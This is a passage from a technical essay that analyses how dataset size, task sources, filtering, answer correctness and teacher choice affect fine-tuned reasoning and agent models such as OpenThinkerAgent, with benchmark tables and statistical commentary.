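| 0 (starting model) | 26.7 | 13.7 | 7.5 |
| 316 | 16.3 | 24.2 | 13.1 |
| 1,000 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 10.9 |
| 3,160 | 30.3 | 24.7 | 16.9 |
| 10,000 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 16.9 |
| 31,600 | 48.0 | not stated | 21.2 |
| 100,000 | 55.7 | 41.3 | 26.2 |

Most rows come from Open Thoughts' model cards: *OpenThinkerAgent-32B-SFT-316*, *OpenThinkerAgent-32B-SFT-1K*, *OpenThinkerAgent-32B-SFT-10K* and, for the largest, *OpenThinkerAgent-32B*. The row for 3,160 comes from a model host's page, Featherless' *OpenThinkerAgent 32B SFT 3.16K* (2026). The scores for 31,600 are calculated from the gains Raoof and colleagues report between that size and 100,000.

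The largest model scored 54.0% on the full SWE-Bench Verified, close to its result on the sample. It averaged 44.8% over seven agent benchmarks, compared with 22.8% for Qwen3-32B without this training. Four of the seven have little or nothing to do with software repair or the command line. They cover medical records, financial research, general assistance and the correct use of software functions, and Raoof and colleagues had not used them while developing the recipe.

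### The fall at small sizes

Training on 316 trajectories lowered the model's SWE-Bench score by 10.4 points but raised its scores on both command-line benchmarks. With 1,000 trajectories, the SWE-Bench score was still 7.7 points below the starting model's. It did not exceed the starting model's score until the dataset reached 3,160 trajectories.

The cause is unclear, but the mix of tasks may be part of it. When Raoof and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-8B on 10,000 trajectories from a single source, training on SWE-Smith gave 32.3% on the SWE-Bench sample and training on SuperUser gave 13.3%. On Terminal-Bench, SWE-Smith gave 6.4% and SuperUser 10.9%. If the 316 trajectories were split evenly between the four sources, only about 160 involved repairing software. That may be enough to change how the model works at a command line but not enough to teach it to find and fix bugs in the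 new style. This conjecture would explain why one score fell as the other two rose.

The starting model's score is also uncertain. Open Thoughts' earlier model card, *OpenThinker Agent v1*, lists Qwen3-32B in the same harness at 5.7% on SWE-Bench Verified and 1.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while the later cards give 26.7% and 7.5%. A 100-task sample could explain some of the SWE-Bench difference, but not the Terminal-Bench difference, because the benchmark has the same name and wasn't sampled. If 5.7% were the right baseline, 316 trajectories would have raised the SWE-Bench score by more than ten points. An untrained model can fail in an unfamiliar harness by writing its commands in the wrong format, so its score may depend heavily on the test settings. The part of the curve from 1,000 upwards doesn't depend on this baseline.

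### The gain per tenfold increase

When scores rise by similar amounts each time a dataset grows by the same factor, a convenient summary is the gain per tenfold increase. For two datasets with *N*₁ and *N*₂ examples and scores *S*₁ and *S*₂, it is

$$
g = \frac{S_2 - S_1}{\log_{10}(N_2 / N_1)}
$$

From 1,000 to 100,000 trajectories, the dataset grows by a factor of 100, or two tenfold steps. The SWE-Bench score rises from 19.0% to 55.7%:

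$$
g = \frac{55.7 - 19.0}{\log_{10}(100)} = \frac{36.7}{2} \approx 18.4
$$

Each tenfold increase in dataset size added an average of 7.7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 10.2 on OpenThoughts-TBLite. The second tenfold increase added more than the first on SWE-Bench (20.7 points after 16.0) and Terminal-Bench (9.3 after 6.0), but less on TBLite (8.1 after 12.2).

When scores rise steadily with each tenfold increase in data, each added trajectory contributes less. On SWE-Bench, one additional point took about 560 more trajectories between 1,000 and 10,000, and about 4,300 more between 10,000 and 100,000. Training takes modest compute. Raoof and colleagues report that it took about half an hour on 3,160 trajectories and five hours on the largest dataset, using 24 machines with four GPUs each. That is roughly 50 and 480 GPU-hours, not counting the teacher's attempts at the tasks.

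The estimate of 18.4 points has several sources of error. For comparable models trained on 100,000 trajectories, the standard error of a SWE-Bench score was 1.4 to 1.7 points. If both endpoints have a standard error of 1.7, the gain per tenfold increase has a standard error of about 1.2. This reflects only repeated tests of the same model, and a second training run at each size could give a different score. The dataset sizes are also nominal. Open Thoughts lists the "100K" dataset at 94,300 rows, and using that figure would raise the estimate to 18.6. The recipe also changed slightly, from seven passes over the data in the runs at 3,160 and 10,000 to five in those at 31,600 and 100,000.

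Raoof and colleagues kept all the training settings the same in a parallel sweep with Qwen3-8B. The model scored 24.3% on the SWE-Bench sample with 10,000 trajectories, 26.3% with 31,600 and 39.7% with 100,000. Its Terminal-Bench score was 7.9% at both 10,000 and 31,600, then rose to 10.9% at 100,000. Each step multiplied the data by the same factor, but nearly all the improvement came in the second. Someone who had stopped at 31,600 might well have concluded that more data no longer helped.

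### More attempts, rewritten tasks and new sources

The 32-billion-parameter model did plateau in one version of the experiment. Raoof and colleagues first tried to enlarge a good dataset of 10,000 trajectories by having the teacher make more attempts at the same tasks. Going from 31,600 to 100,000 trajectories raised the SWE-Bench score by 3 points and lowered the Terminal-Bench score by 2, both within the standard error.

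They concluded that the dataset's tasks lacked variety. The Tezos source shows the problem most clearly, because it has only 997 different tasks. If it supplies a quarter of the dataset, each task appears about 2.5 times among 10,000 trajectories, 8 times among 31,600 and 25 times among 100,000. The teacher's 25th solution to a task probably adds little to the first eight. They could not collect more original tasks from the same site.

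The team then had a language model rewrite the Tezos tasks, for example by adding requirements or making them harder. In an invented example, a question about starting a Tezos node might become a request to start the node on a particular port and write its errors to a log file. The teacher then has to take different steps, so the student trains on a different trajectory. Rewriting increased the number of distinct task descriptions from about 900 to more than 21,000 without adding any new underlying problems. The team allotted each description at least one attempt, and more if GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had written longer responses to it.

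With the rewritten tasks, scores kept rising between 31,600 and 100,000 trajectories, by 7.7 points on SWE-Bench and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench. The simplest explanation is that too little variety in the tasks had been limiting the scores. This is not conclusive, because the team also changed how it distributed attempts among tasks. It is also surprising that rewriting questions about the cryptocurrency Tezos helped so much with repairing software. A separate model, trained on 100,000 trajectories from the same four sources without the rewriting, scored 45.3% on the SWE-Bench sample, 10.4 points less than the final model. On Terminal-Bench, which is closer to the Tezos tasks, the difference was only 4.5 points.

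Rewriting showed no clear benefit in smaller datasets. In an earlier trial with 10,000 trajectories, none of six ways of rewriting tasks reliably improved on the originals. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a similar test with 1,000 training entries drawn from 50 scientific workflows. Increasing the number of task variants per workflow from six to ten moved the Terminal-Bench 2.0 score from 48.3% to 49.1%, a difference well within the error, though the error is too large to rule out a small benefit. Each task appeared at least three times on average with six variants and at least twice with ten, so the test compared two degrees of repetition.

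Another way to add variety is to use more sources. Raoof and colleagues built datasets of 100,000 trajectories from the best 4, 8 and 16 sources in their earlier ranking:

| Sources | SWE-Bench Verified-100 | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 4 | 45.3 | 36.9 | 21.7 |
| Best 8 | 49.0 | 38.9 | 22.9 |
| Best 16 | 40.3 | 33.1 | 20.6 |

Sixteen sources did worse than four on every benchmark. A larger selection has to include lower-ranked sources, and at a fixed total size their tasks replace better ones. When Raoof and colleagues tested sources one at a time on Qwen3-8B, the ninth-ranked source gave 11.0% on the SWE-Bench sample, compared with 32.3% for the first. Eight sources did better than four on all three benchmarks, by 3.7 points on SWE-Bench, but Raoof and colleagues treat this as no reliable improvement and kept the original four. The SWE-Bench gain is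 about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, so a modest benefit remains possible.

The plateau does not necessarily conflict with OpenThoughts3, where 16 answers per question did no visible harm. OpenThoughts3 kept that number fixed and had about 75,000 questions, while the agent experiment kept increasing the number of attempts per task on the same set of tasks. Guha and colleagues left open how the balance between varied questions and varied answers changes with the subject, the dataset size and the model.

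### Sweeps by other groups

Two other projects report similar curves for agents that repair software. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the share of bug reports resolved rose from 6.2% without training to 57.8% with 60,000 examples. The average number of turns fell from about 115 to 94, and the trained model wrote fewer reasoning tokens. *SWE-Master* describes the curve as logarithmic, with saturation beyond 48,000 examples. But on a logarithmic scale, going from 48,000 to 60,000 examples is only about a tenth of a tenfold increase. Even at OpenThinkerAgent's rate of 18.4 points per tenfold increase, that would add less than two points, so a flat end to the curve is weak evidence that the improvement has stopped.

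*daVinci-Env* (2026) fits straight lines on a logarithmic scale to the results of two models trained on its OpenSWE dataset. With the better of two harnesses, Qwen2.5-32B reached 62.4% on SWE-Bench Verified and Qwen2.5-72B reached 66.0%. *daVinci-Env* concludes that the larger model benefits more from additional data because its lead grew from 3.1 to 3.6 points during training. That half-point increase amounts to about two or three of the benchmark's 500 tasks, too few to support the claim.

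Raoof and colleagues compared their dataset, OpenThoughts-Agent, with two other open datasets, SERA and Nemotron-Terminal, by training the same starting models on each at matching sizes. By their account, OpenThoughts-Agent led Nemotron-Terminal at most sizes in the Qwen3-8B sweep, so their broader claim that it gave better results at every size is slightly too strong. The lead also narrowed as the datasets grew. With 10,000 trajectories, training on OpenThoughts-Agent gave a SWE-Bench score of 24.3%, compared with 9.3% for Nemotron-Terminal. With 100,000, the scores were 39.7% and 34.3%. Nemotron-Terminal gained 25.0 points from this tenfold increase and OpenThoughts-Agent gained 15.4, but Nemotron-Terminal still scored lower, which is a reason not to judge a recipe only by how fast scores rise with more data.

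Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal is the largest of the three datasets. Its 32-billion-parameter model, also based on Qwen3-32B, trained on 264,000 trajectories and averaged 40.9% on the seven agent benchmarks. OpenThinkerAgent-32B trained on 100,000 and averaged 3.9 points higher, mostly because it did better on software repair and function calls. The two models were about equal on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the target of the Nvidia data, at 26.2% and 25.1%. On medical records, an unfamiliar task, Nvidia's model scored 62.6% and OpenThinkerAgent 47.8%.

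SERA is harder to compare because its developers generated and tested its trajectories in a different harness, SWE-agent, and a student trained on them learns that harness's commands. Raoof and colleagues therefore plotted SERA's results in both harnesses and calculated its average from the better result on each benchmark. SERA's curve also ends at 47,000 examples, the size of the whole dataset, so there is no evidence about how it would compare at 100,000. Equal numbers of examples can also contain different amounts of text. In OpenThoughts-Agent, for example, keeping only trajectories of five turns or more raised the number of tokens by about 45% for the same number of examples.

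### The claim that 78 examples suffice

LIMI, a 2025 project, concluded by contrast that an agent needs a few carefully chosen demonstrations rather than a large quantity of data. It reported that training GLM-4.5, a large open-weight Chinese model, on 78 examples raised its score on the AgencyBench benchmark from 45.1% to 73.5%. The trained model also beat one trained on 10,000 examples from another dataset.

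In the OpenThinkerAgent series, the model with a training set closest in size to 78 examples used 316 trajectories. It supports part of the claim, since those 316 raised the Terminal-Bench score from 7.5% to 13.1%. But increasing the set to 100,000 doubled that score, and training on only 316 lowered the SWE-Bench score. If 78 examples were enough for any agent, scores should have stopped rising early as the dataset grew.

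However, the two experiments are not directly comparable. GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters, about eleven times as many as Qwen3-32B, and its developers had already trained it for agent work. If the elicitation hypothesis is right, such a model has more existing ability that a small dataset can bring out. The experiments also used different benchmarks, and LIMI's examples were long sessions selected for the kinds of work that AgencyBench tests.

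LIMI's comparison with 10,000 examples has the same weakness as LIMO's comparison with NuminaMath, because the larger dataset contained different material. A direct test would be to train GLM-4.5 on 78, 780 and 7,800 examples like LIMI's and score all three models on the same benchmarks. Similar scores would support the claim for that model, while scores that rose with more data would show that 78 examples helped but were not sufficient.

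### Where extrapolation stops

A sweep over dataset sizes measures the effect of adding data in one way to one model, and adding it in another way can give a different result. Going from 31,600 to 100,000 trajectories is half of a tenfold increase on a log scale. Over that range, adding more attempts at the same tasks raised SWE-Bench scores at a rate of about 6 points per tenfold increase, compared with about 15 for adding rewritten tasks. A forecast for a million trajectories would therefore need to specify how the other 900,000 would be obtained.

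The straight-line trend also can't continue indefinitely. At 18.4 points per tenfold increase in data, OpenThinkerAgent-32B would reach 74% on the SWE-Bench sample with a million trajectories and 100% with about 26 million. The curve will probably flatten well before then, as the remaining tasks become harder. OpenThinker3-7B already scores 93.5% on AMC 2023 and 90.0% on MATH-500, so more data could add little to those scores even if the model continued to improve.

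The teacher may cap the student's performance at a lower level. A student that learns only by imitation has no obvious way to acquire skills that never appear in the teacher's text, although it may combine the teacher's skills better or make fewer careless mistakes. Guha and colleagues say it is an open question whether students level off as they approach the teacher or overtake it. Their sweep to 31,600 correctly predicted that a much larger dataset would help. Raoof and colleagues stop at 100,000 trajectories and say they have not tested whether the trend continues into the millions. They started every SFT run from a Qwen3 model, so their slopes may not apply to a starting model already trained on more agent work.

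## Experiments that fix the number of examples and change their content

An ablation changes one step of a recipe and keeps the rest fixed. If training the same starting model on two datasets of equal size gives different scores, the difference must come from the content of the examples or from chance. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 ablations to build OpenThoughts3 step by step, and Raoof and colleagues ran more than 100 to build the OpenThoughts-Agent recipe the same way.

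| | OpenThoughts3 | OpenThoughts-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Examples per run | 31,600 | 10,000 |
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
| Usual teacher | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-4.7, compressed |
| Benchmarks | Eight in mathematics, programming and science | SWE-Bench Verified-100, OpenThoughts-TBLite, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| Winner chosen by | Average score | Average z-score |

The agent project used z-scores because its benchmarks have very different ranges. Scores on the SWE-Bench sample varied from 0% to 32%, while those on Terminal-Bench stayed below 11%, so a plain average would mostly have rewarded software repair. For a score *s*, the z-score is

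$$
z = \frac{s - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}
$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over all candidates at that step. The choice affects the ranking. The SuperUser questions came second among task sources, ahead of the synthetic bugs in IssueTasks, although their plain average was lower (13.6% against 15.7%). They did best on Terminal-Bench, where a single point counts for more.

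A difference of one or two points between two options is weak evidence that one is better, because it may be due to chance. Both projects happened to train a student on their top-ranked source alone at two separate steps, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary. In OpenThoughts3, the student's average over the eight benchmarks was 38.8% the first time and 39.9% the second, but its mathematics average rose from 50.9% to 54.5%. In the agent project, the average over three benchmarks fell from 18.8% to 16.7%.

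### Sources of questions

Guha and colleagues tested 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. They took 31,600 questions from each, repeating questions when a source had fewer, and had R1 answer all of them, even when the source supplied answers. Any differences therefore came from the questions. The table gives the student's average score on benchmarks in the same subject as the questions. The starting model's averages are calculated from its published scores.

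| Subject | Starting model | Best source | Last-ranked source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 17.3 | 27.5 | 7.0 |
| Mathematics | 46.3 | 58.8 | 38.6 |
| Science | 29.3 | 45.3 | 21.1 |

A strong teacher does not make up for unsuitable questions. R1 wrote every trace, but training on the last-ranked question source still made the student worse in all three subjects.

Suitable questions are hard to identify in advance. In mathematics, questions written by a language model (OpenMath-2-Math, 58.8%) did as well as questions written by people (NuminaMath, 58.5%). The best programming sources were contest problems and "code golf" puzzles, which ask for the shortest possible program. The best science sources were physics questions from Stack Exchange and questions that a language model extracted from organic chemistry textbooks.

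The NuminaMath result also helps explain why training on 100,000 NuminaMath examples with ordinary short solutions made a student model worse in the LIMO paper. NuminaMath questions were among the best available when paired with R1's traces, so the short solutions probably caused the harm.

The agent project found an even wider range among 95 sources of tasks. The best sources gave 32.3% on the SWE-Bench sample and 10.9% on Terminal-Bench. The last-ranked source, AgentTuning-OS, gave 0.0% and 0.4%, below the 5.3% and 1.5% of the untrained Qwen3-8B. The choice of task sources made more difference than any other step in the agent recipe.

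### Mixing sources

Both projects then combined the highest-ranked sources in equal shares, keeping the total number of examples fixed. The table gives the results for programming questions, averaged over all eight benchmarks, and for agent tasks, averaged over three.

| Sources combined | Programming questions | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 41.3 | 18.1 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 18.2 |
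| 8 | 37.0 | 17.5 |
| 16 | 36.4 | – |

Guha and colleagues found that using more than two sources did not help in any subject. They used one source for mathematics and two each for programming and science. Raoof and colleagues concluded that four to eight sources work best for agents, and used four.

The two projects disagree less than these conclusions suggest. For agents, mixing two sources worked as well as mixing four, but there is little evidence that either mixture beats a single source. SWE-Smith alone averaged 18.8% at the previous step, more than any of the mixtures. The better argument for mixing is that it makes performance more even. With four sources, the student scored 8.2% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 4.5% and 6.4% in the two runs on SWE-Smith alone.

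The projects also counted sources differently. Guha and colleagues mixed sources within one subject at a time, and their finished dataset has five sources. The agent project used a single pool for software repair and command-line work, two skills that models learn from different sources. Both results would fit the idea that models learn mainly one skill from each source, so a dataset needs roughly one or two good sources per skill. Neither project tested this directly.

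### Selecting questions

A source can contain millions of questions, far more than a project can generate answers for. Guha and colleagues compared several ways of choosing among them. One method had GPT-4o-mini rate each question's difficulty and kept the hardest. Another had an ordinary language model answer each question and kept the questions with the longest answers. Both did better than filtering with fastText, a simple text classifier, or with embeddings, which represent similar texts as nearby points in space. Answer length worked best for mathematics and science, and rated difficulty for programming.

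Guha and colleagues report a gain over random selection of 4 points in mathematics and 6 in programming. The programming gain looks smaller when compared with the preceding step, in which the two-source mixture scored 41.3% without a filter. The best filter raised that to 43.0%, a gain of 1.7 points.

The agent project repeated the comparison using GPT-5's answers:

| Tasks kept | SWE-Bench Verified-100 | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
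|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest GPT-5 answers | 22.7 | 19.5 | 10.1 | 17.4 |
| Shortest GPT-5 answers | 21.3 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Rated best by a language model | 20.7 | 15.9 | 10.9 | 15.8 |
| Most varied by embedding | 20.0 | 16.4 | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| Random | 19.7 | 14.8 | 7.9 | 14.1 |

Keeping the tasks with the longest answers improved on random selection by 3.3 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference. Keeping those with the shortest answers improved on it by 1.9 points, and the gap between the two is only about one standard error. Raoof and colleagues describe answer length as a sign of difficulty, but difficulty alone does not explain why keeping tasks with short answers also helped. The experiment supports filtering in general more strongly than it supports choosing difficult tasks.

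### Several answers to the same question

With the number of examples fixed, collecting more answers per question means using fewer questions. Guha and colleagues compared 1, 4 and 16 answers per question, combined with three ways of treating duplicate questions: leaving them in, removing exact copies, and removing both exact and near copies.

The results hardly changed. For science questions, all nine combinations averaged between 34.2% and 36.2%. In mathematics, four answers per question did best and 16 came second. Guha and colleagues chose 16 for every subject because it produces many more examples from a source of limited size.

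In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B make 64,000 attempts at mathematics problems for each training set. The sets ranged from 16,000 problems with four attempts each to 500 problems with 128 attempts each. They kept the correct attempts and trained four student models on each set. Average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were nearly the same across the sets, so for contest mathematics at this scale, 500 problems were about as useful as 16,000.

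Another project used few questions but many answers to each. In *Beyond Scaling Law*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe NTele-R1-32B, a model from the Chinese companies ZTE and China Mobile. They started with the 1,000 questions in s1K and used QwQ-32B to generate the traces. They removed traces that were wrong, badly formatted or longer than 16,000 tokens, then dropped the questions that the student model could already answer reliably. For each remaining question, they collected several answers and kept those that differed most, measured by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into another.

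| Training set for mathematics | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 65.6 | 53.5 |
| One trace per question | 1,000 | 79.6 | 73.2 |
| Failed traces removed | 830 | 80.0 | 75.2 |
| Hard questions only | 237 | 79.4 | 72.3 |
| Hard questions, several varied answers | 965 | 81.9 | 77.3 |

The student scored about two points higher on each contest with 965 answers to a small set of hard questions than with 830 answers to 830 questions. This is roughly half a problem, so we can safely conclude only that using fewer questions did no harm. In programming, cutting 846 examples to 230 hard ones lowered the score on medium-difficulty LiveCodeBench problems from 66.6% to 61.2%, and adding varied answers raised it to 70.2%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the answers, but they did not compare varied answers with an equal number chosen at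 random, so the gain may come from the additional examples.

The NTele-R1-32B paper presents its state-of-the-art scores from about 800 examples as a way around the need for large datasets. But the model was built on DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had already been trained on 800,000 examples. The result is evidence of what a small, well-chosen set can add to a reasoning model, but it doesn't show how little data is needed to make one.

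### Removing wrong answers

Most projects discard traces that end in a wrong answer, which can remove a large share of the data. According to Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up open reasoning with OpenThinker 32B*, R1 answered 173,000 questions for the first OpenThoughts dataset, and 114,000 remained after verification.

To test whether filtering helps, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter, and drew 31,600 examples from those that remained. As a baseline, they drew 31,600 at random without filtering. The table gives the results for mathematics questions.

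| Filter | Mathematics average | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None, random half | 64.8 | 41.6 |
| Keep the shortest answers | 63.7 | 41.1 |
| Remove answers not in English | 63.1 | 41.1 |
| Remove answers a GPT model judges wrong | 61.4 | 40.0 |
| Remove answers with long paragraphs | 64.5 | 38.0 |

No filter beat the random half. Removing answers judged wrong lowered the mathematics average by 3.4 points, about 2.4 times the standard error of the difference, possibly because a teacher makes most of its mistakes on difficult questions, so a correctness filter also makes the dataset easier. DeepSeek had removed mixed languages and long paragraphs from R1's own training data. In this experiment, removing long paragraphs from the mathematics traces cut the student's programming average from 14.9% to 5.7%.

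In programming and science, some filters did slightly better than the random half, but none clearly beat training on all 63,200 answers. Guha and colleagues therefore left answer filtering out of OpenThoughts3. The best filter for programming was a classifier trained to distinguish R1's answers from GPT-4o-mini's, so it selected for style rather than correctness.

This conclusion may apply only to small students. Hariri and colleagues, citing the OpenThoughts project, write that verification helped at 32 billion parameters and hurt at 7 billion in later ablations. They do not give the size of either effect. The NTele results, from a 32-billion-parameter student, weakly support the finding for larger students. Removing 170 failed traces from 1,000 raised the AIME scores by 0.4 and 2.0 points and lowered MATH-500 by 0.6. In programming, a similar step raised scores on easy, medium and hard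 problems by 3.9, 0.2 and 1.5 points. These gains are small, but the training used about 16% fewer examples. A group training a 32-billion-parameter model shouldn't assume that it can skip verification because a 7-billion-parameter student did well without it.

The agent project compared three simple rules for filtering trajectories: dropping those that ran out of time, dropping those by subagents (helpers to which the main agent hands part of a task), and keeping only those with at least five turns. It did not test filtering by whether a trajectory succeeded. The five-turn rule did best, averaging 19.9%, compared with 18.4% and 17.1% for the others. A run on unfiltered trajectories at the previous step had averaged 18.2%, so the rule gained about 1.7 points, not much more than the standard error. Raoof and colleagues confirmed that the advantage remained when they matched the number of tokens.

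Part of that gain may be luck, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favors runs that happened to go well. The winning run scored 29.0% on the SWE-Bench sample and 11.6% on Terminal-Bench. The 10,000-trajectory model at the start of the later size sweep used the same four sources and five-turn rule but scored 24.3% and 7.9%.

### What students learn from a flawed trace

If wrong answers do little harm, students must be learning something from a trace besides the problem's solution. Yu and colleagues tested this by training students only on traces with wrong answers. Qwen3-4B generated 16 traces for each of 3,000 mathematics problems, and a program sorted these into 22,222 that ended in the correct answer and 25,778 that did not. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

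| Student | Before training | Trained on correct traces | Trained on wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Training on wrong answers instead of correct ones lowered scores by about one point on average. With a second loss function included, students trained on wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct traces.

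The students evidently did not memorize the wrong answers. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of the 3,000 training problems before training and 34.6% after training only on wrong answers to those problems. The student trained on correct traces solved 36.4%.

Two further tests fit the elicitation hypothesis and suggest that the gains do not come from learning new facts. Yu and colleagues selected problems that the student model could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts, 444 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 643 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Training on many traces for each of these problems improved the models nearly as much as training on 3,000 random problems, although there were few new answers to learn. In the second test, training on traces for science questions raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics average to 44.6%, slightly more than the mathematics traces had.

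Yu and colleagues explain their result with a "behavioral hypothesis" that distillation mainly teaches students to organize what they already know into a sustained, step-by-step solution. However, most of the reasoning in their wrong traces is sound. In one example, the problem is to multiply a long series of fractions in which almost everything cancels. The trace cancels correctly but starts from the second term instead of the first, which gives 503/2 instead of 502. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their result is about local mistakes and may not extend to reasoning that breaks down completely.

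The main traces were also short, at about 1,300 tokens, because Qwen3-4B generated them with its thinking mode off. With thinking on, traces averaged about 9,000 tokens. Using incorrect long traces lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter student's score by 0.5 points and the 4-billion-parameter student's by 2.1 points, so correctness may matter somewhat more in long traces.

In *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Dacheng Li and colleagues altered reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, the teacher behind Sky-T1, before training a student model on them. According to a summary by Hariri and colleagues, shuffling or deleting reasoning steps reduced the student's accuracy more than altering individual tokens did. A shuffled trace has the same length and contains the same facts and words, including every "Wait", so the student apparently also needs to see each step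 follow from the one before.

Whether students also learn habits such as checking is harder to test, but Yu and colleagues' comparison of two loss functions offers some evidence. For a token with probability *p*, some researchers have proposed a loss of −*p* in place of the usual −log *p*. The gradients, which determine how strongly each token changes the model, are related by

$$
\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta(-p)
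$$

The usual loss therefore gives extra weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability. In the invented trace for 7 + 5 near the beginning, the factor 1/*p* is 20 for "Wait" (*p* = 0.05) and 1.25 for "12" (*p* = 0.80). With the −*p* loss, both factors are 1, so the student learns much less from "Wait", where the teacher changes course.

On the 1,300-token traces, the two losses gave similar results. On the 9,000-token traces, which contain many words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", the −*p* loss did much worse than the usual loss: Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 46.4% to 17.0%, and its answers grew from about 14,000 tokens to 29,000. Yu and colleagues suggest that the student failed to learn the difficult transitions, including when to stop. They did not tune the training settings separately for each loss, which may exaggerate the difference. The −*p* loss also affects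 every unlikely token, not only those that begin a check. A direct test would delete only the checks from a set of traces.

### Choosing a teacher

Guha and colleagues compared three teachers on the same questions. Students trained on mathematics questions averaged 71.6% in mathematics with QwQ-32B as the teacher, 64.8% with R1, and 49.0% with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model. Students trained on programming questions averaged 29.5%, 27.2% and 0.5% in programming, respectively. QwQ was the best teacher overall, although R1 is stronger on several benchmarks, leading QwQ by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance examination.

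QwQ's traces gave worse results than R1's in some subjects. The student trained on QwQ's mathematics traces averaged 10.9% on programming, compared with 14.9% for the student trained on R1's, and QwQ's programming traces led to lower science scores than R1's did. Over all eight benchmarks, QwQ still led by 2.6 points when the training questions were in mathematics and by 1.9 when they were in programming.

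The agent project also found that the strongest model was a poor teacher:

| Teacher | SWE-Bench Verified-100 | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, compressed | 28.0 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 18.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 8.2 | 18.6 |
| GLM-5 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 7.5 | 18.3 |
| GLM-4.6, compressed | 26.0 | 17.0 | 6.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 11.9 |

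Raoof and colleagues name GLM-4.7 as the best teacher, but the top three are practically tied. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 have slightly higher plain averages, and GLM-4.7 leads only by z-score. A group mainly interested in software repair might prefer Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.3-Codex was the worst teacher by a wide margin, although it is the strongest of the five on these benchmarks. One possible reason is that OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning since o1, so the student may have seen GPT-5.3-Codex's commands without most of the thinking behind them.

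QwQ and R1 both write out their full reasoning traces, so hidden reasoning can't explain why QwQ beat R1. Wu and colleagues studied this case using the s1K questions. The table compares the AIME scores of four teachers with those of their students, all of which started from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

| Teacher | Teacher's AIME 2024 | Teacher's AIME 2025 | Student's AIME 2024 | Student's AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
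| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 85.7 | 81.5 | 78.8 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.2 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.8 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.3 | 67.3 | 79.6 | 73.2 |

QwQ's student scored highest of the four students and higher than QwQ itself, although QwQ scored lowest of the four teachers. This student had already learned from R1, so the result does not show that imitation alone can take a student past its teacher.

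That history might also explain R1's poor result, since the student may have had little left to learn from another thousand R1 traces. But the same order appeared in students without that history. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 67.5% on AIME 2024 after training on QwQ's traces and 57.1% after training on R1's.

The fact that QwQ and this student both come from Alibaba's Qwen series could explain at most part of QwQ's advantage over R1 as a teacher. When Microsoft's Phi-4 was the student, the model taught by QwQ still outscored the one taught by R1 by 7.7 points on AIME 2024 and 8.8 on AIME 2025, although R1's student did better on GPQA Diamond.

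Wu and colleagues also ruled out trace length as the reason QwQ's student beat R1's. QwQ's traces were longer, averaging about 12,400 tokens against R1's 9,900. The researchers collected several QwQ traces for each question and trained one student on the longest, averaging 13,900 tokens, and another on the shortest, averaging 8,200. The two students scored within half a point of each other on both AIME contests. The student trained on the shortest traces still beat R1's student by 3.8 and 8.8 points, although its traces were shorter than R1's.

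The explanation that Wu and colleagues favor is predictability, which they measure by token entropy. At each position in a text, a model assigns a probability *p* to every possible next token *v*, and the entropy is

$$
H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v)
$$

A value near zero means that one token is almost certain. The median was 0.090 for QwQ's traces and 0.302 for R1's. With natural logarithms, these medians correspond to a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 98% and 2% for QwQ, and 91% and 9% for R1. Wu and colleagues argue that a student can learn more regular text more consistently. They also found that, on most benchmarks, training on QwQ's traces changed the student's internal representations less than training on R1's did, and they connect smaller changes with better performance on unfamiliar tasks.

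Both measurements fit the result, but they compare only two teachers, which differ in many other ways. Predictability also can't be the only requirement, because the ordinary short solutions in NuminaMath leave little room for false starts yet make poor training material. A better test would measure the entropy of traces from many teachers and check whether it predicts how well their students perform.

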